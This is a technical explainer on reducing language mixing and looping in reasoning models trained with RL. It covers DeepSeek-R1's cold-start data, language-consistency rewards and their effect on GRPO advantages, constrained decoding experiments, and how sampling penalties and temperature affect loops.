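1. DeepSeek gathered thousands of varied reasoning prompts.
2. R1-Zero wrote several traces for each prompt at temperature 1.
3. Programs kept only the traces that reached the correct answer in a readable format, and screened them for repetition and mixed languages.
4. Human annotators rewrote traces in a natural, conversational first person.
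5. A language model rewrote more traces in the same style, using the human versions as examples. DeepSeek also told DeepSeek-V3 to translate the thinking into the language of the question.
6. People checked everything the language model had written.
7. DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the result for two or three passes through the data, and then began RL.

Translation can correct traces that mix languages, and also traces that answer a Chinese question entirely in English. A screening filter that looks only for mixing would miss the second kind, because those traces never switch languages.

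The data also contained examples of stopping early, in which DeepSeek-V3 wrote short traces for sums like 1 + 1, following a sample trace that adds 5 and 4 in three sentences. R1-Zero's final summaries gave only the answer, so DeepSeek-V3 wrote a clean solution from each trace, with instructions not to add its own reasoning.

Nobody outside DeepSeek can repeat the procedure exactly. The company says only that it collected "thousands" of examples, and Marjanović and colleagues point out that the dataset's exact composition is unknown.

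### Why the starting text affects RL

RL can reinforce only what the model samples. Suppose a model mixes languages in a quarter of its rollouts, and fine-tuning on single-language traces reduces that to 1%. The share of 16-rollout groups with at least one mixed trace would then fall from about 99% to about 15%. In the other 85%, GRPO would have no mixed trace to reinforce, even if mixed traces are more often correct.

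The pull towards mixing also weakens, because it scales with $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the share of mixed rollouts. In this example, $s(1-s)$ falls from 0.19 to 0.01, so the initial pull would be about a nineteenth as strong.

A weaker tendency to mix languages can still grow over thousands of training steps if the reward doesn't depend on language. By contrast, the cold start and the accuracy reward both discourage endless loops.

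The cold start can also make useful rollouts rarer. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw traces may have potential beyond what people would think to write, and rewriting them in a human style may remove some of it.

### Gains and losses by checkpoint

DeepSeek calls the model Dev1 after cold-start fine-tuning and Dev2 after the first round of RL. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about format, and ArenaHard uses another model to judge responses to users' requests. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics contest, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

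| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |

Dev1 follows instructions far better than R1-Zero but does much worse on contest mathematics, which DeepSeek attributes to the small cold-start set. Dev1 was fine-tuned from the same base model as R1-Zero, not from R1-Zero itself. The base model scored 15.6% on the AIME before R1-Zero's RL, and fine-tuning on a few thousand traces was enough to raise that to 59.0%. RL then raised the AIME score by another 15 points and left IF-Eval almost unchanged, so the gain in following instructions came from the fine-tuning.

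On CNMO and GPQA Diamond, even the final R1 scores below R1-Zero. The cold start may not be the cause, because the RL also differed. R1-Zero trained for about 101,000 GPU hours, compared with 41,000 for R1. R1-Zero's token limit doubled partway through training, while the limit in R1's first RL round stayed at 32,768. That round also included the language-consistency reward.

These scores come from the expanded edition of *DeepSeek-R1*. An earlier edition gave R1-Zero 71.0% on the AIME, and *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on reasoning models, uses that figure for comparison. Dev2 would seem to have overtaken R1-Zero by the earlier figure, but it is slightly behind in the expanded edition.

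None of these benchmarks measures looping or language mixing, but Dev2, the model after the first round of RL, evidently still mixed languages at times, despite both the cold start and the language-consistency reward. DeepSeek sampled about 600,000 correct traces from it and had to remove those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, because the output was sometimes chaotic. DeepSeek then added about 200,000 examples from other tasks and fine-tuned the base model again from scratch, so the original cold-start data reached the final R1 only indirectly, through Dev2's output.

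### RL with and without a cold start

Mistral compared fine-tuning alone, RL alone and both in sequence on Mistral Small 3, a 24-billion-parameter model. *MiMo* (2025) reports a similar comparison for Xiaomi's 7-billion-parameter MiMo-7B.

| Model and test | Fine-tuning only | RL only | Fine-tuning, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3, AIME 2025 | 55.6 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Mistral Small 3, MATH-500 | 93.2 | 95.4 | 95.9 |
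| Mistral Small 3, GPQA | 63.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 |
| Mistral Small 3, LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 |
| MiMo-7B, AIME 2025 | 44.3 | 46.3 | 55.4 |
| MiMo-7B, MATH-500 | 93.0 | 93.6 | 95.8 |
| MiMo-7B, LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.3 | 49.1 | 57.8 |

The combination scores highest on every test except GPQA, where it is about level with RL alone. But some of the gain is ordinary distillation, because the cold start gave these models more than a readable style. Mistral's traces came from Magistral Medium, a larger model that had already been through RL, and Xiaomi used about 500,000 examples, compared with DeepSeek's thousands.

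The cold start also gave Mistral's model much lower entropy, meaning its responses varied less, so Mistral loosened GRPO's clipping rule to let unlikely tokens gain probability faster. When Mistral took a majority vote over 64 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the model trained with both fine-tuning and RL scored 83.3%, compared with 86.7% for RL alone and 90.0% for fine-tuning alone. These scores would fit a model whose attempts tend to share the same mistakes, although the largest gap is only two problems out of 30.

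A cold start with the wrong kind of text can hold RL back. Xiaomi lightly fine-tuned a model, mainly to teach it the expected answer format. That model began RL ahead of the base model but fell behind it after 500 steps. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found the same pattern when it fine-tuned Mistral's 24B base model on conventional short solutions. Scores were higher at first, but accuracy and response length later reached a lower ceiling. Even 100 steps of this fine-tuning limited how much the model later verified and backtracked. Short solutions contain little checking, so the fine-tuned model produces less of it for RL to reinforce.

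*SPEAR* (2026), which combines GRPO with distillation, varied the amount of fine-tuning for Qwen3-4B on MATH. The best result came from using 30% of the training data for fine-tuning and the rest for RL. The paper suggests that more fine-tuning makes the model's attempts less diverse. But using more data for fine-tuning also left less for RL, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

A cold start may be essential if the reasoning format is unusual. *InftyThink+* (2026) trains models to reason over several rounds in a fixed structure, and RL collapsed when the researchers skipped the cold start. In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 62.9% to 48.1% after a cold start taught it a new, code-based way of reasoning. RL then added 29.9 points, so the model, like Dev1, achieved a strong result despite its low score right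 after the cold start.

*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) observes that strong reasoning systems almost always begin with some supervised traces. Magistral Medium is an exception. Mistral trained it with RL alone, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 26.8% to 73.6%.

Magistral Medium also shows that a model can keep mostly to one language without a cold start. In early runs with no language constraints, Mistral often saw English, Chinese and Russian words in the same response. It then translated a tenth of the English problems into six other languages, added a reward for consistent language, and reported minimal switching afterward. The system prompt also told the model to think in the user's language. Any of these measures could have contributed, and unlike R1-Zero, the model was already instruction-tuned when RL began.

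In the GSM8K experiments, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct used almost no English at the start and kept to Ukrainian even without such measures. But MiMo-7B mixed languages when Xiaomi trained it with RL from its base model, and a penalty only partly corrected this.

### Faults that return after clean data

Cold-start data makes language mixing rarer at the start of RL but does not change what RL rewards, so readable starting traces are not enough to prevent mixing later. The most direct evidence comes from DeepSeek's test of the language-consistency reward. Without that reward, a model trained on the same cold-start data as R1 gradually began to mix languages during RL.

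DeepSeek trained the distilled R1 models on the 800,000 later examples, from which it had removed traces with mixed languages. The two distilled models that Li and colleagues tested still switched languages. Most of this switching is unlikely to have come from obviously mixed traces, so their base models are a likelier source, unless the filter missed many traces with only a few foreign words.

Loops persist for another reason even when the training data contains none. DeepSeek kept only reasoning traces that reached a correct answer, which excluded endless loops, but the students trained on them still loop. The account by Pipis and colleagues would predict this, because removing repetitive examples does not make the difficult steps easier to learn.

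A cold start can still help a model that lacks the necessary language skills. *R3S* (2026), a method for multilingual RL, uses one for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was much weaker than the Qwen3 models at writing in the target languages. For the training data, the researchers had Qwen3-8B answer English questions in the target language and kept only correct answers with consistent language. They skipped the cold start for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B.

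### Choosing and shortening traces

Recent recipes screen the traces more closely. *Priming* (2026) removes loops and stutters by looking for repeated word sequences within a sliding window. *HaPRL* (2026), which trains a model to search images by repeatedly cropping them, drops traces dominated by repeated long sentences or by phrases about recovering from a mistake. According to the paper, both patterns survive fine-tuning and return as loops in RL rollouts. The filter removed 700 of 6,757 traces.

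A correct trace can also be a bad example because it changes direction too often. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that R1's traces frequently branch into new ideas without developing them far, and that students trained on these traces do the same. The researchers therefore removed the traces that branched most. If the hedging account is right, this should also reduce looping, because a student gets stuck less easily when its teacher backtracks less. But the researchers compared the resulting models by their scores on mathematics tests, which do not measure looping.

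Overlong traces can be dropped or compressed. The recipe for *iCoder-27B* (2026), a coding model, drops any trace above a length limit rather than truncating it. A truncated trace has no ending, so it gives the student model no example of how to finish. For long debugging and search tasks, *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes compressing the earlier steps and keeping the rest, which preserves examples of persistence that a length limit would remove.

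*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) questions whether student models need whole traces. Its method trains them mainly on segments, and on a small public set of traces it outperformed every filtering method in the comparison. That result is about benchmark performance, so it does not settle whether a student trained on segments learns when to stop.

Longer traces are sometimes better. *PRIOR* (2026) studied models that can call tools such as a code interpreter. Fine-tuning on a small subset of examples with longer reasoning before each call improved results after RL, and not simply because the model called tools more often. In one example, the better model worked out that it had to add up the revenues of all four generations of a product before calculating a percentage. A filter that favours short traces could discard this kind of preparation along with the needless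 checking.

Training loss is a poor guide to whether any selection rule has worked. *HaPRL* reports that checkpoints with a lower loss often produced more repeated crops and recovery loops. The researchers therefore chose their starting point for RL by testing each checkpoint on 20 new prompts and checking, among other things, how often it answered and how often it ran too long. Twenty prompts are enough to catch a severe fault but not a moderate one. A model that loops in 5% of its responses would produce no loops on 20 prompts about 36% of the time.

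## The language-consistency reward and its cost

Cold-start data leaves the reward itself unchanged, so for R1 DeepSeek also added a language-consistency reward. *DeepSeek-R1* defines it as the target-word ratio of the reasoning trace:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}$$

DeepSeek added the language-consistency reward directly to the rest of the reward, both for reasoning problems and for general requests. It ranges from 0 for a trace entirely in another language to 1 for a trace entirely in the target language. If a right answer also earns 1, staying in the target language throughout adds as much to the total reward as solving the problem.

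The ratio doesn't depend on how the foreign words are distributed. A 1,000-word Chinese trace with 100 English words scores 0.9 whether those words form one passage or appear one at a time, though single words could produce up to 200 switches between languages. A technical term with no good Chinese equivalent lowers the ratio as much as a careless lapse into English. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the text makes sense. An endless loop in Chinese gets the full language reward, so the reward does nothing to discourage looping.

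As with length penalties, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn a tiny difference in the ratio into a large penalty. If all 16 rollouts for a Chinese question are correct and only one contains English, that rollout gets an advantage of −3.87, even if 2% of its words are English.

### How the extra term changes an update

In the earlier example, a model wrote eight rollouts for a Ukrainian problem, four in English and four in Ukrainian. Three of the English rollouts were correct but only one of the Ukrainian ones was, so an outcome reward moved the model toward English. The table adds DeepSeek's language reward, which raises the mean reward to 1 and leaves the standard deviation at 0.5.

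| Rollouts | Reward without the term | Reward with it | Advantage without the term | Advantage with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, Ukrainian | 1 | 2 | +1 | +2 |
| 3 wrong, Ukrainian | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 correct, English | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 wrong, English | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The Ukrainian advantages now add up to +2 and the English ones to −2, the reverse of before, so the update moves the model back toward Ukrainian. But the three correct English rollouts and the three wrong Ukrainian ones now have zero advantage. The advantages of the correct rollouts add up to +2 instead of +4, so the update favours correct answers only half as strongly.

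A smaller weight on the language term can preserve more of that signal. Let the weight be $\lambda$. As before, $G$ is the number of rollouts, $s$ the share of them in English, $a$ and $b$ the success rates in English and Ukrainian, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. The English advantages then add up to

$$\sum_{\text{English}} A_i = \frac{G\,s(1-s)(a-b-\lambda)}{\sigma}$$

The pull toward English disappears when $\lambda$ equals the gap between the success rates, which is 0.5 in this example. At that weight, the correct Ukrainian rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each correct English one has +0.58. Wrong rollouts have −0.58 in Ukrainian and −1.73 in English. The advantages within each language sum to zero, and those of the correct rollouts sum to +3.46, close to the +4 without the language reward.

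No fixed weight can match the gap on every problem. A weight high enough for problems where English has a large lead will be higher than necessary on the others, and the gap can change as the model learns.

### What the reward costs in training

DeepSeek tested the reward by training R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without it. The reward kept the language of the traces consistent, whereas without it they gradually became mixed. Math scores were comparable, but coding scores fell slightly with the reward. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people prefer readable traces. The test covered one 7B model and provides little evidence about languages in which a model reasons badly.

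The cost was larger in Ukrainian. For *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, the researchers repeated Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's training on Ukrainian GSM8K with DeepSeek's reward at a weight of 0.5. They also tried three other ways of keeping the model in Ukrainian:

- a threshold reward, which adds 0.5 if at least half of the words are Ukrainian and the response has more than ten words
- filtering, which discards any rollout that is at least half English and samples a new one
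- a lower temperature of 0.8 for the rollouts, with no language reward

| Training | Accuracy | Ukrainian words | English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 70.9% | 0.3% | 96.8% |
| With DeepSeek's language reward | 62.5% | 81.6% | 16.4% |
| With the threshold reward | 62.1% | 85.0% | 11.9% |
| With filtering | 63.8% | 88.0% | 13.0% |
| At temperature 0.8 | 65.6% | 81.2% | 16.0% |

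The formula for the advantages would predict that a weight of 0.5 stops the drift, because the weight is larger than the accuracy gap between the two languages. Before training, Llama solved about 80% of the English problems and 54% of the Ukrainian ones, a gap of about 0.26. This check is rough because the formula compares English and Ukrainian reasoning on the same Ukrainian prompt, while these figures compare problems written in different languages.

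With all four methods, the model reasoned mostly in Ukrainian and reached an accuracy of 62% to 66%. The lower accuracy therefore probably comes from giving up English reasoning, not from a flaw in one of the rewards. The threshold reward also includes a length condition because a model could otherwise earn the language bonus by writing only a few Ukrainian words.

Llama's accuracy was 53.8% before training, so the run with DeepSeek's reward, which reached 62.5%, gained 8.7 points while the model still wrote mostly in Ukrainian. The run without the reward gained 17.1 points, but that model's accuracy on English problems rose by only 0.6 points. It seems to have learned mainly to apply its existing English skills to Ukrainian prompts. For someone who needs to read the reasoning in Ukrainian, the run with the reward made more progress.

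Such progress may be more limited on harder problems. On the Ukrainian version of MATH500, training with the correctness reward alone raised accuracy from 35.6% to 47.6%. The run at temperature 0.8, which stayed in Ukrainian, reached only 37.4%.

The researchers also added the reward when they trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Korean GSM8K, then tested the model on general-knowledge questions in Korean. Accuracy was 31.0% with the reward and 31.5% without it, while the share of Korean words was 75.2% with the reward and 71.6% without it. Guessing on these four-option questions would give about 25%, so the model knew few of the answers either way. The half-point difference is too small to be evidence that the reward lowers accuracy. The reward also had little language drift to prevent, because this model had kept to Korean on GSM8K without it.

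### Other ways to reward a language

Mistral used a language classifier instead of counting words. According to *Magistral*, a program removes formulas and code from the problem, the reasoning trace and the final answer, and the classifier then assigns a language to each. If all three match, the response earns an extra 0.1, compared with 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format.

This design covers the final answer as well as the trace. Because the classifier gives each text only one label, a single foreign technical term is unlikely to lower the reward, but the model also has little incentive to remove the last few foreign words. The earlier study of progressive code-switching found such words in the traces of a model trained with a simple language detector.

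In *LANG*, a response earns a reward of 1 only if the trace and the answer are both in the language of the question, the format is right and the answer is correct. Otherwise, it earns 0.

*GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) also made the language reward depend on whether the answer was correct. A correct answer earns 1, and only correct answers can earn another 0.5 for reasoning in the right language and 0.5 for the right format. In preliminary experiments with low-resource languages, training had collapsed or models had overfit to the format reward, but the final setup avoided both problems.

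The next table applies these three designs to the same eight rollouts, assuming every response has the right format. The last column gives the total advantage of the four Ukrainian rollouts. For comparison, that total was −2 with the correctness reward alone and +2 with DeepSeek's language reward.

| Design | Correct, Ukrainian | Wrong, Ukrainian | Correct, English | Wrong, English | Ukrainian total |
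|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for a correct answer, 0.1 for language | +1.17 | −0.94 | +0.94 | −1.17 | −1.64 |
| 0.5 each for language and format, only if correct | +1.44 | −0.98 | +0.83 | −0.98 | −1.51 |
| All or nothing | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 | +1.51 |

Only the all-or-nothing reward moves the model toward Ukrainian here, and it does this by giving a correct English trace the same reward as a wrong one. If the group contained no correct Ukrainian rollout, every reward would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the problem, even with three correct English solutions.

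The other two designs slow the drift without stopping it, because the example has an unusually large gap between the languages. Mistral's bonus can offset a gap of up to about 11 percentage points, since the bonus is 0.1 and the reward for a correct answer is 0.9. Magistral Medium's actual gap may have been small enough for the bonus to offset. Reasoning in the language of the problem, it scored 73.6% on the 2024 AIME in English and between 63.7% (Chinese) and 69.3% (Spanish) in six other languages, so the largest gap was 9.9 points. These scores are from after training, and the gap during training could have been different.

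Mistral reports that its language-consistency measures preserved performance on reasoning tasks. It suggests that constraining the reasoning language may explain the lower scores in other languages. But the base model had a roughly similar gap, so the scores do not show that the reward reduced accuracy.

In the design used by Dobler and colleagues, a correct answer in the right format earns a reward of 2 with the language bonus and 1.5 without it. The bonus therefore offsets the pull toward English as long as reasoning in English succeeds at most about 1.33 times as often as reasoning in the target language. In the example, it succeeds three times as often. Their training problems probably kept the ratio lower, because each type of puzzle started at its easiest level and became harder only when more than 70% of the last 32 rollouts were correct.

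### English against the prompt's language

Dobler and colleagues used this reward in the broadest comparison so far. They trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families, on arithmetic, logic and other puzzles in 11 languages. One version of the reward favoured reasoning in English, and the other in the language of the prompt. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt.

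A language reward can only reinforce a language the model already uses, so the researchers trained for the prompt's language only if the model used it in at least 2.5% of its traces. After training, on the training languages, 94.9% of responses used the prompt's language when the reward favoured it, and 90.7% used English when the reward favoured English.

On these languages, reasoning in English was more accurate by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The advantage was much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese and German. This fits the idea that the loss of accuracy depends on how well the model can reason in the language.

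In a few cases, the reward for reasoning in English failed to change the reasoning language of Qwen3-4B-Base or Gemma-3-1b-it, and accuracy stayed close to the level reached with the reward for reasoning in the prompt's language. Accuracy was higher when the reward did make the models reason in English. This supports the view that the gain came from the language of the trace rather than from some other effect of the reward.

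Some models had severe losses that are not visible in the averages. After training on Swahili prompts with a reward for reasoning in Swahili, Gemma-3-1b-it was much worse at easy mathematics than before training, averaged over all the test languages. Training on the same prompts with a reward for reasoning in English made it substantially better. Gemma-3-4b-it showed the same contrast after training on Bengali, but not after training on Swahili. Dobler and colleagues ran each experiment with only one random seed, so any single result could partly reflect chance.

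The reward also does not always teach a model to reason in the prompt's language. When models trained to reason in a single non-English language were tested on prompts in new languages, they reasoned in the training language 51.0% of the time, in the prompt's language 35.0% of the time and in English 9.0% of the time. Models trained on all 11 languages at once consistently followed the prompt's language, even when it was absent from training.

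This comparison is between one language and another. It has no runs without a language reward, so it cannot show how much accuracy a model loses when the reward discourages it from mixing languages.

### Blocking one language

Li and colleagues tested the effect of the freedom to mix languages by removing it with constrained decoding, which sets the probability of every token from the unwanted language to zero before the next token is chosen. Formulas are exempt. Without the constraint, QwQ-32B-Preview with greedy decoding mixed languages on most of the Chinese MATH500 problems.

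Blocking English lowered the model's accuracy on these problems by 5.6 percentage points, from 90.6% to 85.0%, a net loss of 28 problems out of 500. This drop is unlikely to be due to chance (paired test, p = 0.0017). Li and colleagues conclude that language mixing improves reasoning and call it a potentially deliberate strategy.

Li and colleagues found the opposite on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, where the model did better when it could write only Chinese. It was also more accurate on the Chinese version of these problems (87.7%) than on the English one (84.3%), whereas on MATH500 it was slightly more accurate on the English version. They suggest that the model tends to switch to English, which usually helps but hurts accuracy on problems it can solve better in Chinese.

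Another possible explanation for the loss on MATH500 is that blocking English forces the model to continue from text it would seldom have written. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "undefined" and 0.04 to the most probable Chinese continuation. With English blocked, greedy decoding takes the Chinese continuation. QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages about seven times per Chinese problem, and roughly half of those switches would have been into English, so an average trace could contain several such forced choices.

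Some of the blocked words also serve a function in the trace. For example, QwQ-32B-Preview often writes "wait a minute" in English before it checks a result in Chinese. If blocking that phrase also prevents some checks, accuracy could fall even if English offers no advantage for reasoning. Constraining the output could also cause loops, which greedy decoding makes more likely. Li and colleagues stopped a trace when they detected a looping pattern.

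Li and colleagues acknowledge that the hard constraint may itself reduce performance. A fairer test would include a control that blocks equally probable Chinese words at similar points. If accuracy fell just as much, the loss would come from the interference rather than the missing English.

The Gaokao Cloze result weakens this objection but does not remove it. Blocking English interfered with those traces too, yet accuracy rose, so interference does not always lower accuracy overall. But if the model reasons better in Chinese on those problems, the benefit of staying in Chinese could have hidden some harm from the constraint. The result also fits poorly with the claim that mixing is a strategy, because the model kept switching to English where that made it less accurate.

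### A probe that chooses when to switch

If some language switches help and others hurt, a program that can tell them apart should improve accuracy. Li and colleagues built one by testing individual positions in QwQ-32B-Preview's traces. At each position, they compared a complete response that switched language with one that did not. They labelled the switch beneficial if only the switching response was correct, harmful if only the other was correct, and neutral if the result was the same.

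Some positions were natural switches. Others were places where the model could easily have switched but did not, which they found with a measure called language entropy:

$$H = -(p_{\text{en}} + p_{\text{zh}})\left(p'_{\text{en}} \log_2 p'_{\text{en}} + p'_{\text{zh}} \log_2 p'_{\text{zh}}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{en}}$ and $p_{\text{zh}}$ are the probabilities that the next token is English or Chinese, and $p'_{\text{en}}$ and $p'_{\text{zh}}$ are those probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. If each language has a probability of 0.45, $H$ is 0.9. If each has only 0.05, because the next token is probably part of a formula, $H$ is 0.1.

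Added up over the training, validation and test data, the labels were:

| Problems | Harmful | Neutral | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 1,227 | 9,199 | 1,255 |
| Gaokao Cloze | 268 | 2,020 | 382 |

On MATH500, a language switch was about as likely to make a correct answer wrong as to make a wrong answer correct, which fits poorly with the idea that switching is generally useful. Some of these effects may also have little to do with language, because changing any token can change the rest of a trace. However, the counts combine natural and forced switches, so they do not show how often natural switches alone helped.

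Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a small neural network that predicts the label from the model's internal activations. During decoding, the program blocks a natural switch if the probe predicts harm. At positions with high language entropy, it forces a switch if the probe predicts a benefit.

In one example, the model writes "in standard notation" in English and returns to Chinese. The program makes it use the English word "notation" again a little later, which Li and colleagues say makes the reference clearer. In another example, the program replaces the Chinese word for "elegant" with the English one. Li and colleagues suggest that calling one's own solution elegant can sound immodest in Chinese. This explanation is speculative, since one trace isn't enough to show why the switch would help with a problem about tangents.

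Over five random splits of the data, the probe raised accuracy by an average of 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze, with standard deviations of 1.01 and 2.12. The Gaokao gain is less convincing because each split left only about 24 Gaokao problems for testing. One problem changed accuracy by about four points, so the average gain was less than one additional correct answer.

The probe's score raises further doubts. Li and colleagues counted each helpful decision as +1 and each harmful one as −1, then averaged over all positions. The average was 0.0056 on MATH500 but only 0.00014 on Gaokao Cloze, with a standard deviation of 0.0040. The probe's decisions therefore had almost no measurable value on Gaokao Cloze, even though accuracy went up.

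Testing probes on datasets they weren't trained on gave similarly uneven results. A probe trained on Gaokao Cloze raised accuracy on MATH500 by 3.00 points, more than the one trained on MATH500 itself. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the Gaokao probe raised accuracy by 3.33 points, or one problem, and the MATH500 probe gave no gain. Almost all the changes are positive, which is encouraging, but they are too small and irregular to show that the probe can detect a useful switch.

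### What happens when a model learns to keep to one language

Training a model to reason in Chinese avoids the main weakness of blocking tokens, which is that the model has to write text that is unusual for it. If mixing languages is valuable in itself, accuracy should remain lower even after this training.

DeepSeek's test gives little support for a large benefit from language mixing in mathematics. Li and colleagues cite the drop in performance under the language reward as a sign that mixing may help, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost accuracy only in coding. Its mathematics scores were comparable, and Li and colleagues tested only mathematics. The two results are compatible if their 5.6-point loss came partly from the blocking itself, though the models also differ in size and training.

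Studies that steer the reasoning language without much training tend to find larger losses. Qi and colleagues (2025), cited by Dobler and colleagues, reported that accuracy fell by up to double digits when models had to think in the user's language. A small amount of training made the models use that language reliably but did not remove the loss. Huang and colleagues (2026) found losses of up to 10 points in Chinese or German when they combined a language reward with prompts that forced the models to reason in the target language.

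The average gap after 500 steps of RL is smaller, at 1.3 to 4.1 points. Dobler and colleagues attribute the difference to longer training in the target language, which would mean part of the usual gap comes from lack of practice. Their study also used different models and problems, and left out language pairs in which the model rarely used the target language to begin with, which probably have the largest gaps.

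None of these steering studies isolates the effect of mixing languages within a trace. A model that loses accuracy when it has to reason in Swahili may simply reason better in English throughout. The single-word switches in QwQ-32B-Preview's Chinese traces raise the separate question of whether mixing itself helps or harms reasoning, because the model is strong in both languages. There is less evidence on that question, and it conflicts. Li and colleagues mention a study by Xie and colleagues (2025) in which mixing harmed a smaller model's reasoning, but they discount it because it used only one set of logic puzzles.

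Using several languages can also help without mixing them within a trace. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) describes a method that samples rollouts for the same problem in different languages, so that RL can compare a wider range of attempts. Adding this method to GSPO, a variant of GRPO that updates whole responses instead of single tokens, raised average accuracy on a multilingual set of grade-school problems by 6.6%. The gain over GRPO was only 1.3%, because plain GSPO had done worse than GRPO.

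## Sampling settings, repetition penalties and token limits

Cold-start data and extra reward terms change the model itself, but someone running a finished model can still change its decoding settings, which control how logits become text. The usual remedy for loops is a higher temperature, and Pipis and colleagues note that most developers of reasoning models recommend it. A higher temperature makes verbatim loops much rarer but doesn't correct the learning errors that cause them.

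### How the settings narrow the choice

Most programs first apply any penalties for repeated tokens, then divide the logits by the temperature, and then remove improbable tokens using up to three rules. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than $p$. Min-p removes every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top token's, and setting that fraction to 0 turns the rule off.

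Some programs use a different order, which can change the result. For example, the three tokens A, B and C have logits 2, 1 and 0, the temperature is 0.6 and top-p is 0.95. If the program applies the temperature first, the probabilities are 0.82, 0.15 and 0.03. A and B together exceed 0.95, so C drops out. If it applies top-p first, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A and B reach only 0.91, so C stays in, and the temperature then lowers its probability to 0.03. At a temperature of 1, the order makes no difference.

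Top-p can also keep a model in a loop. Suppose a model is repeating a 50-token sentence and gives each repeated token a probability of 0.97. Sampling from the full distribution would change the wording somewhere in about 78% of repeats. With a top-p of 0.95, the repeated token is the only one in the nucleus, so the loop continues as it would under greedy decoding. A top-p of 1 gives the model a chance to leave the loop, but it also keeps the tail of improbable tokens. If unsuitable tokens have a total probability of 0.1% at each step, a trace of 30,000 tokens will contain about 30 of them.

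### Penalties for repeated tokens

Three kinds of penalty are common. If token $i$ has already appeared $n_i$ times, with $n_i$ at least 1, they change its logit $z_i$ as follows:

$$\text{presence: } z_i - \alpha \qquad \text{frequency: } z_i - \beta n_i \qquad \text{repetition: } \begin{cases} z_i/\theta & z_i > 0 \\ z_i\,\theta & z_i \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A presence or frequency penalty of 0 has no effect, and neither does a repetition penalty of 1. Suppose that only A has appeared in the text so far, and the temperature is 1:

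| Setting | A (already used) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Repetition penalty 1.1 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Presence penalty 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

The strength of a repetition penalty depends on the size of the logits, so the same setting can be weak in one model and strong in another. Suppose tokens A, B and C have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and only A has already appeared. A penalty of 1.1 divides A's logit by 1.1, which lowers its probability from 0.67 to 0.62. Adding 20 to all three logits leaves the original probabilities unchanged, but the same penalty then lowers A's logit from 22 to 20 and its probability from 0.67 to 0.21.

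All three penalties act on single tokens, while a loop is a repeated sequence. A long trace soon uses most of the common words, including those that could lead out of the loop. If the token that continues the loop and the token that leaves it have both appeared before, a presence penalty lowers their logits equally, so the odds between them stay the same.

The same limitation applies to loops of digits. In a model that writes each digit as a separate token, a long calculation soon uses all ten, and a presence penalty then doesn't affect which digit comes next. A repetition penalty of 1.1 divides all the digits' positive logits by 1.1, which has the same effect on the choice of digit as raising the temperature by 10%. This may be one reason the open models looped on digits so often on LoopBench, even with that penalty.

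A frequency penalty is more likely to break a loop because it grows with each repeat. With $\beta = 0.1$, a token that has appeared 50 times loses 5 from its logit, which divides its probability relative to an unused token by about 150. But the penalty also grows for tokens that a proof needs throughout, such as "the", digits and variable names.

Qwen suggests a presence penalty between 0 and 2 to reduce endless repetition in Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026. Qwen warns in the model card that a higher value may occasionally cause language mixing and a slight drop in performance. It does not explain the language mixing, but this may happen because the penalty makes words less likely once they have appeared. In a long English trace, most of the useful English words have already appeared, while their Chinese equivalents have not, so the penalty affects only the English ones.

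Suppose the next word has a 90% chance of being a particular English word, a 5% chance of being its Chinese equivalent, and a 5% chance of being some other word. If the trace has already used all of these words except the Chinese one, then at a temperature of 1, a presence penalty of 1.5 raises the Chinese word's probability to 19%, and a penalty of 2 raises it to 28%. A setting meant to stop repetition can therefore introduce stray foreign words. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in practice.

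### Looping rates at different temperatures

When Pipis and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in their AIME tests, all nine reasoning models looped less. Loops mostly disappeared at the higher temperatures.

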